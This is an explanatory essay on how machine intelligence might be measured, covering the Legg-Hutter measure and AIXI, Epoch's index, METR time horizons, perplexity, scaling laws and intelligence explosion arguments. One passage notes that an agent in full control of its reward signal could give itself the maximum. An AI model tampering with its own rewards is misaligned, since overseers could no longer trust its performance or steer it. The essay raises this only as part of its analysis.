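Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered searches through a finite set of options for the one with the lowest cost. They showed that any two search methods perform identically after examining the same number of options, when performance is averaged equally over every possible way of assigning costs from a finite list to the options. On this average, a method that moves towards better options does no better than one that moves towards worse ones or chooses at random.

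A small example shows why. Four closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are 16 possible fillings. If someone opens two boxes and finds a 1 in each, four fillings are still possible, and each unopened box contains a 1 in exactly two of them. The same would be true whatever the first two boxes contained. Their contents give no information about the unopened boxes, so no strategy can be better than another.

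Critics have argued from this theorem that no agent can be more intelligent than another in general. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, did prove a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires all environments to have equal weight, whereas their measure gives simpler ones more. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everybody says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, although the first four numbers don't rule out 58.

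The reply depends on the world being fairly simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that a preference for simplicity is enough to learn from simple data, but that nearly all possible strings of data are complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor. Without the razor, the definition still needs some other unequal weighting of environments, because equal weights can leave no differences between agents to measure.

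### The ceiling

No agent can receive a reward of more than 1 in any environment, and the weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every score is strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment gives every agent the full reward and another gives every agent none.

Exponential growth therefore can't continue forever on this scale. An agent that scored 0.1 and doubled its score every year would reach 0.8 after three years and would need an impossible 1.6 after four. However, the gap between the agent's score and the highest possible score can keep shrinking. If the highest possible score is 0.9 and the gap halves every year, the agent's score goes from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and each year's gain is half the one before.

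*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) says that, at face value, such a ceiling makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but gives several reasons for caution. One is that the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. If intelligence is defined as 1 divided by the remaining gap, the same agent goes from 1.25 to 2.5, 5, 10 and 20, which is exponential growth without limit. The essay finds the original scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 on it is always small. But it adds that a tiny difference between two nearly perfect agents might be decisive, as split seconds are in sport.

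Nobody knows where people stand on the scale either. If they scored 0.0001 and the ceiling were 0.9, their score could double thirteen times. According to the essay, it is doubtful that people are already close to the top, but not impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that an explosion might also level off well below the limits of intelligence.

The ceiling is also partly a convention, because Legg and Hutter chose to cap the rewards. An environment could, for example, give an agent with a fortune of F dollars a single final reward of 1 − 1/F. An agent with $1,000 gets 0.999, and one with $1 million gets 0.999999. An agent could multiply its fortune tenfold every year and hardly raise its score. The proven bound on the score therefore doesn't limit everything an agent might achieve.

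### AIXI, the agent at the top

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter defined it, and the measure was later derived from it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI by combining a method of prediction with a method of planning.

Ray Solomonoff published the method of prediction in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and combines their predictions in proportion to these weights. Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 6 bits long and alternates forever, while the other is 10 bits long and switches to all 1s after the sixth digit. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/1,024, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the method predicts a 0 with a probability of 16/17, or 94%. If a 0 follows, the method discards the second program.

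Solomonoff's method learns fast. If a 1,000-bit program that uses no randomness generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting it, however long the sequence continues. Each time the method predicts a digit wrongly, the programs that made the same prediction drop out, and they hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes it is at most 2^−m. The program that generates the sequence never drops out, so the total cannot fall below that program's weight, 2^−1000, and m cannot exceed 1,000.

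AIXI applies this method to environments that respond to its actions. For each possible action, it calculates the probability of every response, then the best action after each response, and so on as far ahead as it plans. It then takes whichever first action has the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because this calculation already favors trying an unfamiliar action when the information is likely to add more reward later than the attempt gives up now.

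AIXI has the best weighted average, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, so by the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "yes". The man then shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive, but it would be odd to call that player more intelligent.

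#### What an approximation costs

No computer can run AIXI, partly because it would need to know which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so. No general method can determine this. Some uncomputable quantities can be approached by a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter, in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), proved that AIXI in its standard form can't be approached even in this way. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, a finite calculation may be unable to establish that they are exactly equal. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by constructing a version that only has to come within a small margin of the best action, and this version can be approached.

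Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before the first round, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs whose estimates are proved never to be too high. In each round, it runs those programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXItl does at least as well as any single program it keeps. A program that acts well but has no such proof might still beat it.

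Each round takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 quadrillion years for one action, and 100 bits is only enough for about a dozen characters of text. Each additional bit doubles the time, as each extra item did for the try-everything packing program. The search through the proofs, which happens only once, takes even longer. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations to AIXI generally need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in intelligence. Cleverer approximations exist, but none is practical at scale.

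Hutter admits that the factor 2^l is unreasonably large, but argues that the theory has reduced the problem of AI to computational questions. That is an achievement in defining the problem, but most of the difficulty lies in the computational questions.

### Three objections to the measure

#### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes the complexity of any object by no more than the length of a translator between the old machine and the new one. This fixed number of bits hardly matters for very complex objects, but a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

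Leike and Hutter use this freedom to make the score depend almost entirely on an agent's first action. In one of their environments, starting with action A gives full reward forever, and starting with action B gives none. They assign this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that starts with A therefore scores more than 0.999 even if it does nothing useful afterwards, while one that starts with B scores less than 0.001 however well it could learn later. More generally, they prove that any computable rule for acting, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

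AIXI can go wrong in the same way. Leike and Hutter give it a reference machine that puts great weight on environments where any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. As long as the routine offers more reward than a set threshold, AIXI sticks to it and never discovers whether departing would have ended its reward. This AIXI can score close to the minimum when judged on an ordinary machine. The reference machine doesn't have to be obviously strange either. If the threshold is a thousandth, it needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

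In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would barely change the scores of highly intelligent agents. That may still be true of natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". The choice of machine can change how agents rank, and saying that one agent is twice as intelligent as another has no fixed meaning without specifying the machine. But scores stay below 1 on every reference machine, so the argument against endless exponential growth still holds.

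#### Computing cost

The score measures reward per round but doesn't account for how long the agent takes to choose an action. The perfect slow learner, which takes a billion years over each answer, would therefore score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that a lookup table of AIXI's early actions can also get as close to the maximum as desired, if the table is large enough and later rewards count for less and less.

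Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their measure. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They respond to Ned Block's argument about the lookup table by saying that they don't care how a machine gets its results. They see efficiency as an important but separate goal.

Hutter's example of codebreaking shows how much this leaves out. Breaking a common type of cipher requires finding the prime factors of a large number. AIXI needs to learn very little to do this, because the public key and the encrypted message already determine the answer. Hutter therefore counts the task as easy for AIXI, even though the calculation is extremely slow. Similarly, an agent that receives a new 3-SAT formula every morning has all the information it needs, and AIXI would solve every formula that has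 a solution. The ceiling on the score depends on what an agent can't know in advance, not on computational hardness. Hardness, the basis of Keith Adams's argument, affects how close a real machine can come to that ceiling.

For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. The C-Test, an existing test of this kind, asks questions such as which letter follows a, d, g, j, and has given sensible results with people. But the measure counts the running time of the program that generates the problem, not the time the agent takes to solve it.

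#### Goals as rewards

The measure treats every goal as maximizing a stream of numerical rewards. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because they work for agents that can't understand instructions, as treats do in training a dog. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* proposes replacing the rewards with a utility function, which rates outcomes rather than signals, and questions the cap on total reward.

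The difference matters once an agent can tamper with its reward signal. Legg and Hutter concede that if an agent had complete control of its rewards, it could give itself the maximum, and the framework would become meaningless. They say a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues the rewards, but they treat this system as part of the environment to keep the theory simple.

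Adding up the rewards also assumes that success at one thing can be traded against success at another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this assumption in the weights. Someone who rejects it can still use the separate scores V(π, μ), but can call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that this test almost never lets us rank one agent above another. For any agent, some computable environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else, so no agent is worse than another in every environment.

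### How its inventors use it now

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote Genewein and colleagues' 2026 report, which places AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single continuum of intelligence. The report describes its use of the score as "not literal", and it sets no numerical thresholds and calculates no scores for real systems. It instead uses the theory to picture intelligence as something that can keep increasing well beyond the human level, towards an endpoint that no computer can reach.

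Genewein and colleagues also list problems with the theory. AIXI models only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it can't represent a world that contains itself or a rival AIXI. A recent extension of the theory addresses this. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be the wrong standard for a machine that has to be useful in this one. Restricting the measure to tasks that matter to people would help, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

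Genewein and colleagues say that training a large model to predict text can be viewed as a limited form of Solomonoff's prediction, to which developers then add planning and search. This connection gives some theoretical support to the idea that present methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also say that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

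## What it would mean for intelligence to grow exponentially

Genewein and colleagues picture intelligence as a continuum but put no numbers on it. Anyone who claims that intelligence grows exponentially needs a numerical scale on which 20 means twice as much as 10. Numbers that only show order, like house numbers along a street, aren't enough.

### When "doubled" means something

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales of measurement by how freely their numbers can change without any loss of information.

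An ordinal scale only ranks things. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and each mineral scratches the ones below it. Because only the order matters, the labels could just as well be 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. Suppose a laboratory improves a coating by one place a year, from 5 to 8. Its hardness rises linearly with the usual labels but exponentially with the new ones, from 32 to 64, 128 and 256, although the coatings are the same.

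An interval scale has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 50 and 68, and the second number is no longer double the first.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, where there is none of the quantity. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or feet. Temperature also has a ratio scale, which starts at absolute zero. On that scale, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of 3.5%.

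Saying that intelligence has doubled, or that it grows tenfold a year, therefore requires a ratio scale. An interval scale supports a weaker claim about gains. If something gains 1 point in one year, 2 in the next and 4 in the year after, its yearly gains are doubling, wherever the scale's zero is. Even this weaker claim is meaningless on an ordinal scale.

A true zero doesn't settle everything, though. When a computer doubles in speed every year, the try-everything packing program can test twice as many selections each year but handle only one more item. Both counts have a true zero and both are correct. Whether the program's ability grows exponentially depends on which count someone chooses to call its ability, and no further measurement of the program could decide that. (Legg and Hutter's score also starts from a true zero, but it can't double for long because it can't exceed 1.)

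### One series of models, three curves

Suppose a company releases one model a year and researchers measure each model in three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Score on a fixed test | Index with equal steps | Longest task, in hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | ¼ |
| 2 | 75% | 110 | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 120 | 4 |
| 4 | 96% | 130 | 16 |
| 5 | 99% | 140 | 64 |

The test score gains 25 points, then 15, then 6, then 3, so on a chart, progress appears to run out. The index gains 10 points every year, so its chart is a straight line. The length of the longest task quadruples every year. In this example, each 10-point gain on the index triples the odds of a right answer and quadruples the task length. The odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 81 to 1. Anyone who knows these rules can convert one column into another, apart from rounding, so all three contain the same information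 about the models.

Something similar has happened with real models. The newsletter Understanding AI lists results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score rose from 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 88.7% for GPT-4o a year later and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 the year after that, so the gains shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5. On an index that combines many tests, the same three models scored 126.2, 128.8 and 137.5, so the gains more than tripled, from 2.6 points to 8.7. MMLU had little room left for improvement because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating.

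### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method supposes that each model has a capability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a, which describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is then

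score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test still end up on the same scale if other models link their tests.

The size of a point is arbitrary. On Epoch's original scale, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year. Epoch has since stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the present scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. Percentage comparisons, such as GPT-5 scoring 19% higher than GPT-4, have no meaning because shifting the zero would change them.

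Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record for 2026 in November, with 174 points against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The straight line Epoch had fitted to earlier models predicts 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction range that ends at about 174, so the record is at the edge of what steady linear progress would produce. One such model is weak evidence that progress is speeding up, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index, mostly because AI now helps with the research.

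Taken at face value, the index has so far followed two straight lines with a bend between them, and neither is exponential. But equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in capability. The formula determines how much capability separates a score of 50% from a score of 75%, and a differently shaped S-curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The same data could also be shown as exponential growth. On any one test, each equal step in C multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, so if Epoch published those odds instead of the index, the straight lines would become exponential curves.

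Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and regards it as consistent with a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in a separate measure based on task length. It notes that both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. But researchers were also writing many new tests of mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning at the time, and the new models were best at these tasks, so some of the acceleration may come from the change in tests.

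### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the separate measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

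A model has a two-hour horizon if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The half is an average across tasks, not the portion of each task that the model can do. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, however many of them a model solves.

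Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a time horizon has doubled. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its original data, which run from 2019 to 2025. A more recent figure is four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve is harder to rule out, because its early part looks exponential. METR has seen no slowing, and without any to measure, small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

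#### How good the ruler is

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reruns the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The doubling time is more stable because an error shared by all tasks doesn't affect it. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that increases with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more able people, for example, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that.

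In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined a different assumption in METR's method, that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose much as METR supposes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved at a steady pace would cover the first increase quickly and then appear to slow down.

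METR's tasks are also too short to measure the latest models well. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. A working month is about 167 hours, and at a doubling time of four months, models would go from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones in a little over a year. To measure those models, somebody would have to write month-long tasks and pay several experts to spend a month on each.

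*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and open-ended work that no program can mark. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

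Such results support the complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that compares METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work there is messier than the test tasks. On OpenAI's own research, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extended trend implies. METR says in milder terms that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that its task times reflect a new recruit with no knowledge of the project. The essay makes the more damaging claim that the gap between test tasks and real work is widening. If the gap were a constant factor, the real horizon would still grow exponentially, but would reach each length later.

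#### Small errors and long tasks

A small rise in test scores can accompany a large increase in the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a chain of 69 steps. At 99.5% the chain is 138 steps long, and at 99.9% it is 693 steps, about ten times the original length, although accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point.

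This picture is crude because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but it shows that cutting the error rate by a fixed percentage every year produces exponential growth in the length of tasks a machine can complete. Whether accuracy or task length better describes intelligence is again a choice. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is barely noticeable when a machine answers single questions, but it makes a large difference when the machine runs a project unsupervised.

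### Predicting the next piece of text

A third measure, log-perplexity, doesn't use tasks. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and they express each prediction as a set of probabilities. Log-perplexity measures how wrong these predictions are. To calculate it, we take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, drop the minus sign, and average the results. The log-perplexity would be 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 0 for a model that always gave it a probability of one.

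On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this number as a common yardstick for AI companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He published OpenAI's figures, measured on internal computer code that the models had not seen in training. The middle column below converts these figures into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token.

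| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | about 50% | unknown, but he expects further major ones |

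Pachocki argues that ordinary tests eventually stop being informative, as MMLU did, while prediction error has remained informative across generations of models. He wants companies to agree on a minimum prediction error that none will go below until they can monitor their models better, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither an initial limit nor a date.

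Log-perplexity has a true zero as a measure of prediction error, but as a measure of intelligence it gives little more than a ranking. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.7. The drops from 0.99 to 0.91 and from 0.84 to 0.76 are both 0.08, but there is no evidence that they are equal gains in intelligence.

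#### The unknown floor

No model will reach zero error, because text is partly random. Even somebody who knew a programmer's habits perfectly couldn't be certain what name she would choose for her next variable. This randomness sets a minimum error, and nobody knows how large it is.

How much progress the published figures represent depends on the floor. The models' error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.3, the avoidable error fell from 0.69 to 0.46, a cut of one third. If the floor is 0.6, it fell from 0.39 to 0.16, a cut of almost 60%. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, but he also expects each smaller gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but then a flattening curve is compatible with linear, exponential or any other growth in intelligence, so it can't be evidence for any of them.

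#### What perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning drastically improves a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, yet it scored 27 points higher on Epoch's index. Someone tracking only perplexity would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

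Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.8, and another splits the same text into 200 longer tokens with an average error of 1.0. The total error is 200 for both, so they predict the text equally well, but the first has the better log-perplexity. Dividing the total error by the number of characters in the text would remove this difference, though companies would still have to agree on a text. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI said companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a model with a low score isn't necessarily accurate.

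The curve falls steeply in 2026, but the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that its shape might be an artefact of the measurement. The small sample of unseen text lends some support to his doubt. Pachocki attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for successful answers. This can make the model far more capable without improving the perplexity score of the model it started from, so a limit on perplexity would leave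 companies free to keep improving models this way. That is a serious objection to using perplexity as a limit, but less of an objection to publishing the figures.

### What goes in and what comes out

The clearest exponential growth in AI is in what companies put into it. Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of effective compute from three factors:

- Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year.
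- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms need only about a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance.

Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or 11.25, which they round down to ten. Tenfold growth each year for ten years would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. But the factors are uncertain, and that uncertainty compounds too. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at six times a year, which would raise the yearly product to 22.5 and the ten-year total to about 33 trillion.

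Even this input depends partly on how people measure performance. Engineers can count chips and dollars directly, but to work out the gain from algorithms, they have to choose a level of performance on some test and measure how much computing it takes to reach it, so the result can vary with the test.

Cheaper computing also produces a kind of exponential growth, even if machines become no more capable. If the computing cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a cautious figure, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Far more people could then run it.

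#### Scaling laws

Scaling laws connect the input to prediction error. In a common form, the error L of a model trained with computing power C is

L = floor + a ÷ C^b

where researchers find the floor and the numbers a and b by training models of different sizes. Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 paper that made these laws famous, and it put b at about 0.05 for language models. With that value, ten times the computing power reduces the avoidable error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a millionfold increase takes six years.

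Exponential growth in computing therefore makes the avoidable error shrink by a constant percentage each year, so the total error levels off towards the floor. Amodei states that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities, but that also requires a link between prediction error and capability, which the laws don't provide. Genewein and colleagues say that the laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes break down.

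The chain of steps gives one possible link, but it predicts far too little growth. If errors per step fell by 11% a year, task length would grow by about 12% a year, while METR has measured growth of three to eight times a year. The comparison is rough, because errors in predicting text differ from errors in carrying out a task. Still, it suggests that most of the growth in task length had other causes, such as training models to reason and use tools, which fits with GPT-5.2's mediocre perplexity. Extrapolating a scaling law won't account for these causes.

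#### Intelligence as a logarithm

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the blog post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The base-10 logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3, so if resources grow tenfold every year, intelligence rises by one unit a year under Altman's rule. Exponential growth in resources would therefore produce only linear growth in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect linear growth in capability if returns diminish in this way and exponential growth if capability rises in proportion to effective compute, and they think anything in between is possible.

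Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, which appears to support Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. But this pattern may come as much from Epoch's choice of scale as from how machines improve, because the index already measures the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If the same results were expressed as odds, intelligence would rise as a power of resources and therefore exponentially over time.

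In the same post, Altman claims that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The economic part of that claim is easier to test than any claim about intelligence itself, because money has a true zero and companies keep accounts.

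## Whether self-improvement can keep growth going

AI can do AI research, so the companies that build it also use it. A model that speeds up this research helps produce the next model sooner, and that model may speed up the research further. People who expect growth to continue far beyond the human level, or even to accelerate, usually base their prediction on this feedback loop.

### The argument from Good to Chalmers

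The statistician I. J. Good stated the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the argument in 2010. With its hidden steps written out, it goes roughly like this:

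1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing such machines.
2. That machine will design a better one, which will design a better one again, and so on.
3. Each gain in ability brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to make further improvements.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops it early.

Good's own words cover only the first two steps, which aren't enough. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, the next is 5% better than the first, the one after that is 2.5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is ever more than 22% better than the human designers. The third step, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, rules this out, so the argument depends mostly on it.

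Chalmers gives only brief support for the claim that gains stay proportional. He points out that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that gains stay proportional through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design skill, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design skill alone, which is all the self-improvement loop needs. But the example would then fail, because the difference in design skill between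 Turing and an average person was large.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let A stand for the ability to improve AI, measured by how much research gets done in a year. An A of 1 is the output of some reference team of people, and an A of 2 is twice that. A simple equation for the loop is

dA/dt = c·A^k

The left side is the speed at which A grows. The number c sets the initial pace, and k determines how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^k, so the speed doubles when k is 1. The proportionality thesis is therefore the claim that k is at least 1.

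Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − k)ct)^(1/(1 − k)), or e^(ct) if k is exactly 1. Here is what it gives when c is 0.5 per year:

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | – |

The three columns hardly differ in the first year. With k = 1, growth is exponential and A doubles about every 17 months. With k = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. With k = 1.5, each takes 0.7 times as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea of such hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Yampolskiy reports in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that Eliezer Yudkowsky compared different returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence and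 named his three paths, from least to most steep, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode".

"Fizzle" is a slightly misleading name, at least for this equation. With k = 0.5, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but A still grows without limit and reaches 100 times its starting value after 36 years.

The infinity in the last column isn't a forecast either. A real machine needs some minimum time to design and build its successor, so there can't be infinitely many successors in four years. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, likewise rejects a literally infinite growth rate. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population, and that curve also reached infinity, in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off during this century.

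So the practical question is how far growth gets before something slows it down. In one model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Even if something slows growth a week before the 18-month mark, intelligence will already have increased enormously. Gwern makes a similar point in *Complexity no Bar to AI* with the example of a runaway train, which is out of control long before it approaches the speed of light.

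### Does design get harder too quickly?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks self-improvement would not sustain itself. In an essay that Gwern quotes, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He says an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

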